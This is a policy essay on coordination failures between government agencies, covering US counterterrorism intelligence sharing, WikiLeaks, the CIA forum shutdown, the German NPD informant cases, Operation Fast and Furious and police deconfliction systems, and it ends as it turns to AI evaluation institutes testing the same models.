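The NCTC did not really deny this. It told the committee that "no one entity within the IC [intelligence community] has sole responsibility" for connecting separate pieces of intelligence. Two Republican members of the committee, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, quoted this reply with some exasperation in their additional views. They wrote that Congress had created the center precisely so that someone would have that responsibility.

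They also said the center concentrated on broad assessments and on support for senior policymakers. A daily report called "Threats and Threads" covered the most serious plots, but no single office examined the rest. This arrangement is bad for catching plots early, because a partial lead nearly always looks minor until somebody has investigated it.

The government had deliberately given the CIA and the NCTC overlapping duties so that one might catch what the other missed. In December 2009, analysts at both were preoccupied with Yemen and missed the same thing. Chambliss and Burr still wanted the overlap as a useful check, but argued that it was no substitute for giving one agency ultimate responsibility.

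The White House reached a similar view, though it saw no need for another reorganisation. Its review found that nobody had taken charge of the threat reports and made sure they were acted on, and that its own national security staff had not noticed this. It called for a process to track leads and hold agencies accountable for following them up.

On January 7, 2010, President Barack Obama ordered the intelligence agencies to assign specific responsibility for investigating every lead on a high-priority threat. The NCTC then set up a Pursuit Group, with teams of analysts who worked only on finding and following such leads. They looked for connections that were not obvious or had not been resolved, and passed what they found to the FBI, the CIA or the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which could act on it. Most of their results are secret, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the teams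 have achieved. Still, the teams were better suited to the failure than another shared database would have been.

The State Department also told embassies to include a suspect's visa status in every warning they sent. Officials loosened the watchlisting standard, and by the end of 2010 a credible tip from a single source could be enough to add someone to the list, the Washington Post reported.

A looser standard catches more people who have done nothing. The Associated Press reported in early 2012 that the No Fly List had roughly doubled within a year, to about 21,000 names. Appeals were difficult because the government would not normally tell people why it had listed them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence told Congress in 2017 that, by 2016, DHS had fully implemented new procedures that let Americans on the list see the unclassified part of the evidence.

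The Senate committee also wanted more analysts to see more of each other's files, including the CIA's operational cables. A panel under John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, reviewed the failure for Blair. Its *Report to the Director of National Intelligence* (2010) endorsed three of the committee's classified recommendations but opposed one that would have expanded access to certain counterterrorism information. The committee stood by its advice. Before the end of the year, WikiLeaks had published a very large set of classified US documents, which people who worried about wide access could cite as an example.

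### The diplomatic cables

On November 28, 2010, WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes secret documents, and several newspapers began releasing about 250,000 cables between the State Department and its embassies. More than half were unclassified, about six percent were marked Secret, and none was Top Secret. But the cables contained American diplomats' frank opinions of foreign leaders and the names of people who had spoken to the diplomats in confidence.

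The source was Chelsea Manning, then known as Bradley, a 22-year-old army intelligence analyst in Iraq. As part of the effort to share more information after 2001, the State Department had put many of its cables in a database on SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for material classified up to Secret. Hundreds of thousands of people could use SIPRNet, so an analyst studying militias near Baghdad could read cables from Iceland without breaking into the State Department's computers, and could copy them onto a disc without setting off an alarm.

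The harm from the leak is hard to assess. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, called the consequences for foreign policy "fairly modest". The US ambassador to Mexico resigned after President Felipe Calderón objected to what the ambassador had written, and Ecuador expelled the US ambassador. In September 2011 WikiLeaks published the whole collection without removing names, which put some of the diplomats' contacts at risk.

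The State Department responded to one person's misuse of SIPRNet by cutting its database off from the network. Other agencies could still get cables by other routes, but soldiers and officials who had relied on SIPRNet could no longer browse them there.

The Defense Department decided who could log on to SIPRNet and what they could copy, but diplomats' relationships suffered when its controls failed. These incentives matter for any sharing scheme, because an agency that hands over its files relies on another agency's security and bears much of the loss if that security fails.

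Obama's longer-term answer was Executive Order 13587, *Structural Reforms To Improve the Security of Classified Networks* (2011). He signed it in October 2011, seventeen months after Manning's arrest, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *White House issues executive order in wake of WikiLeaks reports* (2011). The order did not tell agencies to stop sharing. It required every agency with a classified network to:

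- name a senior official to oversee both sharing and protection
- set up a programme to detect insiders who might leak or steal information
- assess its own compliance and report the results every year

A new task force under the attorney general and the director of national intelligence had a year to write minimum standards for the insider programmes, which could include monitoring what employees did on their computers. The order also created an office for sharing classified information safely and put it under the program manager of the Information Sharing Environment. That official's job had been to get agencies to share more, so the same people would now have to consider the risks of both withholding information and leaking it.

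This was a sensible compromise, since broad access is easier to defend when someone notices a user downloading a quarter of a million documents. But it did not solve the problem, and in 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of files far more secret than the cables.

### Three inspectors general look again

In March 2017 the inspectors general of the intelligence community, DHS and the Justice Department published a joint *Review of Domestic Sharing of Counterterrorism Information*. Three Senate committees had asked for it. The inspectors' staff interviewed more than 450 people and visited 25 cities to see how federal agencies worked with each other and with state and local police.

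The inspectors found much that was encouraging and concluded that the agencies were committed to sharing information. In June 2015, officers in Boston stopped a man who was planning to attack the police, largely because federal and local authorities had shared information. On the day of the Paris attacks that November, the FBI held a three-hour conference call with all 78 fusion centers, the state and local offices that collect and pass on reports about threats.

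They also found that the FBI and DHS were interfering with each other's work. The FBI leads terrorism investigations, but DHS has its own investigators and intelligence officers. Relations were worst between the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations, a part of DHS's immigration enforcement agency that investigates the illegal movement of people, goods and money. FBI managers complained to headquarters that these investigators were doing the FBI's work. The investigators heard about the complaints and thought the FBI neither understood nor valued what they could do.

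Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another part of DHS, worked much better with the FBI. Some CBP officials plausibly attributed this to their agency's distinct powers and unique information about travellers, which the FBI needed. Two agencies probably cooperate more easily when each has something the other lacks than when they do similar work and may compete for the same cases.

The overlap could also leave work undone. DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis is supposed to turn information from state and local police into reports for the intelligence agencies. The FBI, which also has a duty to report, often prefers to keep such information within its investigations. Most of the office's field staff felt that they needed the FBI's permission to report on terrorism, although nobody had given the FBI a veto. About 43 percent of those interviewed had stopped trying, partly to stay on good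 terms with the FBI, and about 21 percent more had made informal arrangements with their local FBI office.

The written agreement that should have settled such questions dated from 2003, before the NCTC or the director of national intelligence existed. Without an up-to-date agreement, cooperation depended on personal relationships, which ended when someone changed jobs.

Some other problems were more mundane. The FBI runs joint task forces on terrorism with other agencies. In the eight areas the inspectors examined, a fifth of the participating agencies had no representative on the task force's executive board, and 39 percent of those with a representative missed at least half the meetings. Federal prosecutors ran a separate series of terrorism meetings that often covered the same ground. Some DHS staff had to drive up to three hours to reach a room where they could read highly classified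 material. One joint report by DHS and three fusion centers, on extremists who might attack military sites, was in production for about two years.

The review made 23 recommendations. Two were for all three organisations, to review the 2003 agreement and to formally establish one body to coordinate terrorism information sharing. The inspectors had listed seven existing councils, committees and boards with some role in this, and found little connecting them. Eight recommendations went to DHS alone, nine to the Justice Department and the FBI, and four to the office of the director of national intelligence and the NCTC.

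The agencies appear to have carried out many of the joint review's recommendations, at least formally. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2017) shows that four of the six involving the intelligence director's office were closed by the end of September 2017. The public version does not identify the other two. *Recommendations Issued by the Office of the Inspector General* (2022) lists 883 recommendations from the Justice Department's inspector general that were still open at the end of May 2022. None came from the joint review, which suggests that the department and the FBI had satisfied him on theirs. Neither document covers the eight recommendations made to DHS alone. One of these, which bore most directly on the quarrel with the FBI, called for joint guidance on who should report what. DHS accepted it, but the joint review listed it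 as open until DHS could show its inspector general written guidance developed with the FBI.

An agency can also close a recommendation without showing that the problem is fixed. To close the one about poor attendance at task force meetings, for example, the FBI had to show that it had told its field offices to stress the importance of attending and that they had passed the message on, but not that attendance had improved.

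In June 2016 the director of national intelligence put the Information Sharing Environment's office under another unit, and its budget fell by 21 percent the following year. The director's office told Congress that the merger had made both units more effective. The merger also left the program manager with less independence and less money just as the inspectors were asking for stronger central coordination.

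## Two cases in which agencies damaged each other's work

Before the attacks of 2001 and 2009, US agencies failed to use what they collectively knew. Agencies can also damage each other's work. In 2008 the US military shut down a website that the CIA was using to watch extremists, although the CIA had objected. In Germany, intelligence offices had so many paid informants among the leaders of a far-right party that an attempt to ban the party collapsed in 2003.

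### The forum the CIA wanted to keep

Almost everything public about the American case comes from the Washington Post's *For cyberwarriors, murky terrain* (2010). The Post relied mainly on four former senior officials, who spoke anonymously because the operation was classified. Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA at the time, would neither confirm nor deny that the site existed. The Post did not name the site. Jihadica's *Spy Forums*, an entry on a blog about jihadist movements, noted that many extremist forums had gone offline in 2008, so there were several candidates.

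According to the officials, the CIA and the Saudi government had set up the site some years earlier as a honeypot, a forum that attracts extremists so that intelligence officers can watch them. Saudi officers used it to find and arrest some people before they could carry out attacks.

By early 2008 dozens of Saudi fighters were entering Iraq every month, and American commanders believed that extremists were using the forum to plan attacks on US troops. General Ray Odierno, a senior commander in Iraq, asked for it to be shut down.

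A task force on cyber operations, with members from the CIA, the Pentagon, the Justice Department, the White House's National Security Council and the staff of the director of national intelligence, debated the request. The CIA argued that the government would lose a lot of intelligence if the forum closed. The NSA replied that the military could legitimately attack the site to defend its troops, and the agency's director, Keith Alexander, gave a presentation to the group. One Pentagon official thought the military had no authority to attack the site. The task force also considered whether the attack might disrupt other computers, and most members expected limited damage and a large benefit.

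The members then had to decide whether the operation was a covert action, which the government would have to report to the intelligence committees in Congress, or a traditional military activity, which would not require briefing any committee. The commanders won on both points, and the military went ahead without telling Congress. One former official recalled that once the Defense Department had said that soldiers were dying, "it's hard for anyone to push back".

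A military unit at Fort Meade, Maryland, took the forum down and also disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas. One participant said the effect was "the only thing that caught us by surprise."

Some Saudi officials had known about the plan, but several princes were "absolutely furious" at losing the site. US officials also had to placate the Germans. The CIA complained that the military had upset an ally and carried out a covert action without authority.

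The two sides never agreed on what the forum was. A counterterrorism official who defended the CIA's position told the Post it was a general meeting place for extremists, not a pipeline for fighters. He said the government did lose intelligence and the users moved to other sites. Evan Kohlmann, a terrorism researcher, thought closing such a forum could interrupt its users for only a day or two, because extremist groups kept copies on servers around the world. If so, the military gained very little, and the users went somewhere the CIA might not be able to watch them. But nobody has published evidence on whether the closure prevented any attacks, and commanders who believed the forum was getting their soldiers killed could hardly have let it keep running. Joseph Wippl, a former CIA officer, said in Boston University's *U.S. cyberattacks CIA Web site* that the military would always sacrifice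 a clandestine operation if American lives could be at risk.

In the Post's account, the agencies met, the CIA explained what it would lose, and the military knowingly destroyed the CIA's source. Jihadica called the lack of coordination between the agencies "appalling", but that criticism doesn't really fit this account. The task force would have learned nothing new from a register that warns of overlapping operations. Its members needed an agreed way to weigh an intelligence source against a threat to soldiers, preferably applied by someone without a stake in the answer. Alexander, who presented to the task force, also oversaw the attack.

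### Presidential rules for cyber operations

The agencies already had some rules in 2008. The Defense Department, the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies had made an agreement in May 2007 about attacking and spying on computers. *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy* mentions the agreement in a footnote. President Obama issued this directive, known as PPD-20, in October 2012, and Edward Snowden later leaked it.

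PPD-20 required agencies planning cyber operations to coordinate with each other and prevent conflicts between their operations. For operations meant to disrupt or damage computers, officials had to consider "intelligence gain or loss", the risk of retaliation and the effect on relations with other countries. They also had to consult the State Department and the CIA's station chief in any country where they expected effects. Any operation reasonably likely to have serious consequences for foreign policy needed the president's approval. Agencies could take policy disagreements to a committee of their deputy heads and then to a committee of cabinet members.

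Several of these rules look like responses to the forum case and would have made it harder to overlook the Germans. However, the directive does not mention the case, and its drafters may have had other operations in mind.

The rules were seriously tested in 2016, when US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, attacked the Islamic State group's propaganda networks in Operation Glowing Symphony. CyberScoop's *Top Secret documents show Cyber Command's growing pains* describes the command's internal reviews. One briefer complained that the deconfliction processes "were too immature to execute". Other agencies' objections went up to cabinet level and took so long to settle that Cyber Command could not carry out part of the operation as planned. Ash Carter, then defense secretary, later wrote that when Cyber Command produced something useful, the intelligence agencies tended to delay it or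 try to stop it because they wanted to keep collecting information.

So the intelligence agencies, which had lost the argument in 2008, could now hold up the military. *What new documents say about US partner cyber operations* (Pomerleau, 2020) describes another internal assessment, which found that deconfliction had placed unnecessary restrictions on military commands. Cyber Command later adopted a standard script for the process. The military conducted these reviews itself, so it paid more attention to the delays than to any intelligence sources the delays may have saved.

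In 2018 President Donald Trump replaced PPD-20 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which remains classified. The Pentagon's top lawyer said in a speech that the memorandum allowed the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for urgent military operations in cyberspace. John Bolton, then the national security adviser, wrote that the old process had been "frozen solid" because other departments wanted to control the Pentagon. He added that the Pentagon did not want oversight from anyone.

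Four years later President Joe Biden's administration negotiated a partial reversal. CyberScoop's *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops* (2022) reported that an agreement Biden had not yet signed would give the State Department more say over whether to warn a country before the military acted on computers there. Gary Corn, Cyber Command's former chief lawyer, objected that deciding each case in the White House would defeat the purpose of delegation. Michael Daniel, Obama's former cybersecurity coordinator, argued that more senior officials should review operations that carried more diplomatic risk or were likely to do more damage.

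Daniel's rule seems sensible, since it would let routine operations go ahead quickly. But it depends on officials predicting an operation's effects, and in 2008 most of the task force thought the damage would be limited.

The newest public directive is the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), which Trump signed in August. The memorandum set up a programme in which vetted private American companies spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt their computers under federal supervision. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must consult each other before either approves an operation. Trump gave them 60 days to write procedures. These had to include deconfliction with the intelligence agencies, federal law enforcement, the Pentagon and the State and Treasury departments, as well as a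 way to take account of other agencies' interests.

More operators mean more chances to hit someone else's source, so how this deconfliction works is important. The memorandum leaves the details to a classified annex.

### A party with informants among its leaders

The CIA at least saw the damage coming. In Germany it built up over years, and no office set out to cause it.

In early 2001 the German government and both houses of parliament asked the Federal Constitutional Court to ban the National Democratic Party (NPD). The party had about 6,500 members and won less than half a percent of the vote in national elections. Only this court can ban a party under the German constitution, and only if the party seeks to undermine or abolish the democratic order or endangers the state's existence. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had called the idea "a bit of political hygiene", according to DW's *German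 Court Throws Out Attempt To Ban Right-Wing Party* (2003).

Germany's federal domestic intelligence office and its sixteen separate state offices watch extremist groups partly through paid informants. *FCC suspends hearing in NPD Party Ban Case* (Hanebeck, 2002) explains that these informants are members of the groups, not undercover officers. They usually joined by choice, and an intelligence office later began paying them for regular reports. They may mislead the office to help their cause or make things up to keep getting paid.

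The applications for the ban ran to almost 600 pages and relied on what NPD officials had said and done. The intelligence offices received repeated requests to check whether any of the officials quoted there were informants. They may have checked, but they told nobody the results, because they wanted to protect their informants. Government ministries supervised the offices, but evidently no minister was willing or able to make them answer.

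One of the people quoted was Wolfgang Frenz, a former senior NPD official who had worked for the intelligence office in North Rhine-Westphalia. In August 2001 the office told a civil servant at the federal interior ministry about him, but the civil servant reportedly forgot to pass this on. The court then chose Frenz as one of fourteen people to give information at its hearing in February 2002. The office contacted the ministry again because he might tell the judges about his intelligence work.

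On January 16 another civil servant, Klaus-Dieter Schnappauff, mentioned Frenz to one of the judges during a phone call about organisational matters. He did not say that the office had dropped Frenz in 1995, reportedly for becoming "too radical". The applications quoted only statements that Frenz had made in 1998 or later. That weekend, officials and their lawyers met to discuss whether to tell the court about Frenz. Schnappauff was there but did not say he had already mentioned him to a judge. The group decided to wait, over the objections of two of parliament's lawyers. On January 22 the judges called off the hearing, apparently still unaware that Frenz had stopped being an informant years earlier.

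Within days it emerged that Udo Holtmann, the NPD's chairman in North Rhine-Westphalia, was also an informant. The applications quoted him too, and the office he informed for had not stopped using him.

### Why the informants spoiled the evidence

When an NPD leader calls for an authoritarian state, his speech is evidence of what the party wants, but it is much harder to interpret if the government is paying him. He may believe what he says or may be trying to keep his colleagues' trust, and his contact at the intelligence office may have encouraged him. Statewatch's *Racism and Facism; Germany; Informant scandal halts NPD ban* reported that some informants in the party had acted as agents provocateurs. Even an informant who tries to stay in the background has to take part in meetings and votes, which changes what the party does, and nobody can tell afterwards what it would have done without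 him.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Discontinuation of proceedings regarding the prohibition of the National Democratic Party* (2003) gives figures for three dates that the court examined. On each date, informants made up less than 15 percent of the party's leaders, and each state's leadership included one or two on average. Statewatch reported that the government eventually admitted that at least one in seven of the party's national and regional leaders had worked for the intelligence services at some point.

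One or two informants in a state party's leadership probably seemed reasonable to the office that ran them. But there were sixteen state parties as well as the national party, and there is no public sign that anyone had counted all the informants before the court became involved. Two offices could have taken statements by each other's informants as independent proof of how extreme the party was.

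The federal government was still in touch with an informant in the party's national leadership long after it had applied for the ban, and someone also approached another national leader to recruit him. The government was therefore paying a person who might hear the party plan its defence against the ban.

The NPD asked the court to end the case, and the court did so on March 18, 2003, although four of the seven judges thought it could continue and only three thought it could not. In a case about banning a party, the law requires six votes, two thirds of a full panel of eight, for any decision that puts the party at a disadvantage, and the court held that refusing the NPD's request would be such a decision. With only seven judges voting, two opponents would have been enough to stop the case.

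The three judges who wanted to stop the case thought that the party's leaders should not have included informants while it was going on, because a leader who also owed loyalty to the government could not freely help the party defend itself, whether or not he passed on any information. These judges also objected that the applications relied heavily on statements by current and former informants without identifying them as informants.

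The other four saw no sign that the government had steered the party. They wanted to hold a hearing, establish the facts and then decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence. They also pointed out that the authorities had a duty to protect people from dangerous groups, which might require continued surveillance during a court case.

The four had a point about Frenz, who made the quoted statements about three years after his office had dropped him. But the court could examine the evidence properly only if it knew who the informants were, and the offices had avoided that question for a year.

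A body like the American task force might have helped here, although the task force could not save the CIA's forum. One trusted official with all seventeen offices' lists could have compared them with the draft applications and told the lawyers which quotations to remove, without naming any informant to anyone else. The official would also have known how many informants were in the leadership, though the offices would still have had to withdraw them.

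### The second attempt

In December 2012 the Bundesrat, the chamber of parliament that represents the states, voted to seek a ban again, and it applied to the court a year later. This time the intelligence offices had prepared. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017), the party's national and state leadership had included no informants since at least December 6, 2012, eight days before the vote.

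Mense (2015) reported in *Rückenwind vom Staat* that the new case stalled early on because the court demanded proof that the informants had gone. State interior ministers and other officials signed statements confirming this, and the Bundesrat submitted supporting documents with some passages blacked out. The judges accepted these, reasoning that anyone who signed a false statement would run a considerable personal and political risk, since it might cause the whole case to fail. This let the offices keep their informants' names secret, but the court had to trust the people who signed.

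The judgment set out rules for future cases:

- Intelligence offices must drop any informants on the party's national and state executive committees, at the latest when the plan to seek a ban becomes public. They must not keep in touch with them to get more information.
- The applicant must show that its evidence does not come from informants. If doubts remain about an item, the court will not use it.
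- The authorities may keep watching the party in other ways, but not in order to learn its legal strategy.

The rules combined views from both sides of the 2003 vote. The ban on informants at the top followed the three judges who had stopped the first case. The idea that the court can often exclude tainted evidence and continue the case came from the other four. The rules did not require offices to drop informants among convention delegates or parliamentary staff, because the court thought these people had much less influence.

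Despite these precautions, an unrelated police operation gave the NPD a new argument. In the summer of 2015, police in North Rhine-Westphalia were watching a right-wing extremist they considered dangerous, to find out where he would live after his release from custody. Two members of the NPD's leadership in the state picked him up, so the police watched them too. The NPD cited this as evidence that the authorities were spying on its defence. The judges believed the police's explanation, but a less convincing one could have seriously harmed the case.

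In January 2017 the court found no procedural reason to stop the case and unanimously refused the ban. It had no doubt that the NPD wanted to replace German democracy with an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people, and it found that the party was working systematically towards this goal. But the constitution allows a ban only if there are concrete signs that a party might succeed, and the judges saw none. The NPD had won 1.3 percent of the vote in the 2013 national election and no longer held a seat in any state parliament.

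Withdrawing the informants had therefore solved the problem that ended the first case, but the intelligence offices had gone more than four years without informants among the party's leaders, and the attempt to ban the party still failed.

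## Operation Fast and Furious and the police systems that flag overlaps

It seems that nobody in Germany compared the intelligence offices' lists of informants before the court case began. American police agencies use shared databases for this kind of comparison. In December 2009, an analyst at the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) looked up a suspect's phone number in one of them and found that the federal firearms bureau, the ATF, was investigating the same man. The two agencies met the next day, but the ATF's investigation, Operation Fast and Furious, still went badly wrong.

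### Two thousand guns

On October 31, 2009, a gun shop told the ATF's Phoenix office that four men had been buying large numbers of AK-47-style rifles. Agents soon concluded that the men were straw purchasers, people who buy guns for someone else and lie about it on the paperwork, and that the guns were going to Mexican drug cartels.

The ATF and federal prosecutors in Arizona decided to delay arresting the buyers because they wanted to charge the whole organisation. The aim itself was reasonable. *Review of ATF's Project Gunrunner* (2010), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG), criticised the ATF for concentrating on straw purchasers and neglecting the traffickers above them. But in Phoenix, agents watched buyers load rifles into cars, followed them for a while and did not seize the guns.

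About 40 people bought more than 2,000 guns, for roughly $1.5 million in cash. Agents seized only about 100 of them, according to DOJ OIG's *A Review of the Department of Justice's and ATF's Implementation of Recommendations* (2016). Many others turned up at crime scenes in Mexico and the United States. On December 14, 2010, gunmen killed Brian Terry, a US border agent, in southern Arizona. At the scene, investigators found two rifles that one of the ATF's suspects had bought in January 2010.

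### What the DEA and the FBI knew

DOJ OIG's *A Review of ATF's Operation Fast and Furious and Related Matters* (2012) gives the fullest account of the dealings between the agencies. In late November 2009, the ATF's lead agent asked a DEA colleague to run six phone numbers through a DEA database. None matched, but the database recorded the request.

The DEA's Phoenix office was investigating a drug courier called Manuel Marquez. On December 10 one of its officers saw Marquez talking to Jacob Chambers, a straw purchaser in the ATF's case. Four days later, the DEA's analyst looked up Chambers's number and found the ATF's earlier request. At the meeting on December 15 the ATF explained that Chambers worked for Manuel Celis-Acosta, and the DEA agents realised that Celis-Acosta might be the unidentified "Manuel" in their own case. An ATF camera had also filmed the DEA's officer during his surveillance.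 The DEA gave the ATF its information on gun trafficking and promised to pass on anything new.

The DEA kept its promise on December 19, when it told the ATF that Celis-Acosta was about to deliver 32 rifles to a buyer in El Paso, who would take them to Mexico. The ATF's lead agent replied that it was too close to the holidays to find people for surveillance. The DEA did nothing either, since the deal did not involve drugs, and the delivery went ahead on December 22.

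The buyer was a subject of a joint DEA-FBI drug investigation that had begun on December 4, more than two weeks before the delivery. The ATF learned this, and his full name, from another DEA office in March 2010. The ATF did not understand his importance to the trafficking group until March 2011, after prosecutors had announced the charges. The inspector general's public report blacks out his name and exact role but describes him as a possible source of Celis-Acosta's money.

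A report by congressional Republicans, covered in Marfa Public Radio's *Report Blames ATF Agents For Botched Gun-Trafficking Operation* (2012), went further. It said that the DEA and the FBI had already been investigating two of the ATF's targets, and that the two later became paid informants. If so, the ATF was working its way up towards people the government would later pay. But this was a partisan report about a political scandal, so the claim needs more support than the rest.

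The ATF did not use the information, and DOJ OIG thought the agency had missed a very significant chance to reach higher levels of the conspiracy. Agents could have watched the El Paso delivery or approached Marquez after the DEA's case ended in early February 2010, when he faced drug charges and had a reason to cooperate. The lead agent said she had not felt free to contact him because of the DEA's case, but she had never asked, and the DEA's agents said they had expected the ATF to act. Instead the ATF obtained its own wiretaps. Eight months later it was not much closer to knowing who financed the guns or how they crossed the border.

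It is less clear that the ATF would have stopped the guns. By January 2010 it knew from the DEA that Celis-Acosta was sending them to Mexico, and it still chose to wait. A DEA supervisor said he asked at a meeting that month why the guns had to reach the border before anyone could seize them, and that the others ignored him. Better use of the DEA's information might have ended the case sooner, which would have removed the reason for letting guns go. But on January 16, less than four weeks after the El Paso delivery, the suspect bought the rifles that investigators later found near Terry's body, so even quick progress might have come too late.

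### Keeping the immigration investigators away

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) investigates the illegal export of guns, so it had a good claim to join the case. The ATF mostly tried to keep it out. After 42 guns were seized in the Mexican border town of Naco in November 2009, the head of the ATF's Phoenix office told prosecutors that "we are advising ICE to stand down".

On December 8 police in Douglas, Arizona, found nine rifles hidden behind a car's rear bumper and referred the case to ICE. An ICE agent asked the ATF's tracing centre who had bought them. The ATF's lead agent had told the centre not to release results for guns in her case, so the ICE agent got no answer, but she was told of his request. She phoned him and asked ICE not to investigate further. The arrangement detected the overlap but left the ATF to decide whether to tell ICE.

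The informant behind the Douglas seizure had offered to carry guns for a smuggling group, and ICE's agents wanted him to collect some in Phoenix in a vehicle with a tracking device. The ATF worried that this would compromise its investigation, and ICE's managers dropped the plan at the request of the ATF and the prosecutors. The ICE agent, who thought the ATF's case was a "train wreck", asked to have nothing to do with it. The tracked vehicle might have shown how the guns reached Mexico, which the ATF badly wanted to know.

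The ATF and ICE also had trouble coordinating outside Phoenix. DOJ OIG had found in 2010 that they rarely investigated gun trafficking to Mexico together and did not consistently tell each other about their cases. The agencies had signed a coordination agreement in 2009, but agents and supervisors misunderstood it or did not know it existed.

### The guns from the Zapata shooting

On February 15, 2011, members of the Zetas cartel attacked two ICE agents on a Mexican highway, killing Jaime Zapata and wounding Victor Avila. Cartridge cases and the attackers' statements linked two American guns to the scene, though the bullets were too damaged to show which guns had hit the agents. DOJ OIG's *A Review of Investigations of the Osorio and Barba Firearms Trafficking Rings* (2017) examined what the government had known about the people who supplied the guns.

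The rifle came through Manuel Barba, a drug dealer in Texas. On May 26, 2010, Barba told a DEA informant that he was involved in a deal for 20 AK-47s. A DEA agent wrote this down but took it for boasting. He told neither the ATF nor the prosecutor, and when the DEA arrested Barba in June, nobody asked him about guns. The prosecutor agreed to Barba's release in July so that he could help with other drug cases. On August 20 one of Barba's straw purchasers bought the rifle.

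The inspector general declined to say that a call to the ATF in May would have prevented the sale, because too many other things would have had to go right. But he thought it highly unlikely that Barba would have been free to traffic the rifle if the DEA and the prosecutor had not made mistakes. So the DEA's failure to alert the prosecutor probably mattered more than its failure to call the ATF. A search for matching names would not have helped much, since the ATF did not learn of Barba's gun trafficking until August, so someone at the DEA had to recognize that the remark was relevant to the ATF.

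The other gun, a pistol, came from Otilio Osorio, who bought it at a Dallas gun show in October 2010. In November, ATF agents saw him and his brother deliver 40 guns during an operation connected with a DEA case. The agents had grounds to arrest both men, but the Dallas office waited for instructions from the DEA. The DEA had no plans to send any and no objection to an ATF investigation. One ATF agent had assumed otherwise, and his supervisor came to believe someone had asked the ATF to stand down. An ATF colleague in Laredo even wrote that "you are good to open a case". The Dallas office first approached the brothers in late February 2011, after Zapata's death. Osorio already had the pistol before the wait began, but his group bought 60 guns between November and February.

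These agents were so anxious not to interfere with another agency that they did nothing, and one phone call would have cleared it up.

The Justice Department's main remedy for poor coordination was to have the deputy attorney general meet the heads of its law enforcement agencies every quarter. DOJ OIG reported in 2016 that six meetings had taken place since February 2013, about half as many as a quarterly schedule implies, and the inspector general closed his recommendation. He also wanted the DEA to tell its agents when to contact the ATF about guns, but it had not done so by March 2017.

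### How a pointer index works

Police distinguish two kinds of deconfliction. Event deconfliction compares the times and places of planned operations, such as raids, surveillance and undercover purchases, mainly so that officers do not point guns at each other. Target deconfliction compares suspects, phone numbers, vehicles and addresses, and can reveal that two agencies are investigating the same person even if neither has an operation planned. The DEA's discovery of the ATF's interest in Chambers was a target match.

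The United States has three nationally recognised systems for flagging overlapping police events. RISSafe belongs to the Regional Information Sharing Systems, a network of six centres that serve police forces. Case Explorer and SAFETNet grew out of a federal programme for areas with heavy drug trafficking. Officers once had to check the three systems separately, but by about 2015 they were linked. Kshemendra Paul, then program manager of the Information Sharing Environment, said in Federal News Network's *Database integration clears new path for law enforcement information sharing* that one query now reached all three.

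The link is a pointer index. The National Criminal Intelligence Resource Center (NCIRC) guide *Officer Safety Event Deconfliction Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) sets out the steps. An invented case makes them easier to follow.

A sheriff's detective plans to buy guns undercover in a motel car park at 7 p.m. on Thursday. On Wednesday she enters the address, date and time in RISSafe. The software compares her entry with the other operations there and sends a query to Case Explorer and SAFETNet. A federal drug team has already entered a plan in SAFETNet to watch the laundrette across the street between 5 p.m. and 10 p.m. The times overlap and the places are close together, so the software records a conflict and gives it a number.

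Staff at a RISSafe watch centre, which is open all night, alert the detective, and SAFETNet emails the drug agent. Each receives the other's name, agency and phone number, along with a reference number. The detective calls, and the agent says that his team will be parked nearby and would like the area kept quiet that evening, so she moves her gun purchase to Friday. Neither learns who the other's suspect is.

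To also find out whether anyone else is investigating the seller, she has to run his name or phone number through a target system. HIDTA's *Case Explorer* describes one that checks these details against other agencies' cases through the El Paso Intelligence Center, a federal office.

### What the systems cannot settle

The systems are free, and NCIRC reports that they cover every state and US territory. There is little evidence of their effect. The 2016 guide says that 1,501 officers had died on duty in the previous ten years, but it doesn't say how many died because two police operations collided. It also says that officers "often" discover a shared suspect after entering an event, but gives no figure.

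In 2013 a national advisory council urged all police agencies to use the systems, which suggests that many were not doing so, and three years later New York's SAFETNet had yet to join the link. Overlaps can also be missed because of timing. The ATF's check in November 2009 came too early to find anything, and the match appeared in December only because the DEA searched again. If the detective had entered her purchase from the car park, she might have reached the drug team before the alert did.

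Some matches will be false alarms, as when two teams visit the same apartment block on unrelated business. Wider limits on time and distance produce more of these calls, and officers may start to ignore them, while narrower limits miss real collisions. (A register of AI tests would need a similar compromise.)

The hardest problem comes after officers contact each other about an overlap. NCIRC's guide tells them to do this before they act and to resolve any conflict, but it does not name anyone to decide if they disagree. After the DEA's match, one side shared its information generously and the other made poor use of it.

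Later evidence comes from a joint review of the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the part of ICE whose disputes with the FBI appeared in the 2017 review of counterterrorism. DOJ OIG's *DOJ and DHS OIGs Release a Joint Review of Law Enforcement Cooperation* (2019) noted that the two agencies' powers to investigate crimes overlap heavily. For the review, DOJ OIG and DHS OIG sent a survey to all 2,948 FBI and HSI agents on the southwest border. Only a third completed it, and agents with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, so the results are a poor guide to how often conflicts go unresolved.

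Both departments already required their agents to use certain deconfliction systems, yet the inspectors recommended training on those rules. Many agents blamed unresolved conflicts on a lack of trust, according to The Washington Times (2019), and bad experiences with the other agency reduced trust further. The inspectors wanted the FBI and HSI to sign an agreement on overlapping investigations. The FBI accepted this, but ICE replied that a single agreement for the whole border would be "counterproductive and restrictive" and would stop local managers from working out better arrangements.

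ICE had some reason for doubt, because its 2009 agreement with the ATF had achieved little. But local arrangements work only if the people who make them trust each other, and many of these agents did not.

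## Government institutes and outside evaluators testing the same models

Two institutes can test the same AI model without interfering with each other, because the developer can give both of them access at once. They are more likely to waste a week of the limited time before release on duplicate work, or to produce results that nobody can compare. The American and British institutes started working on these problems in 2024.

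### From a joint test to a division of labour

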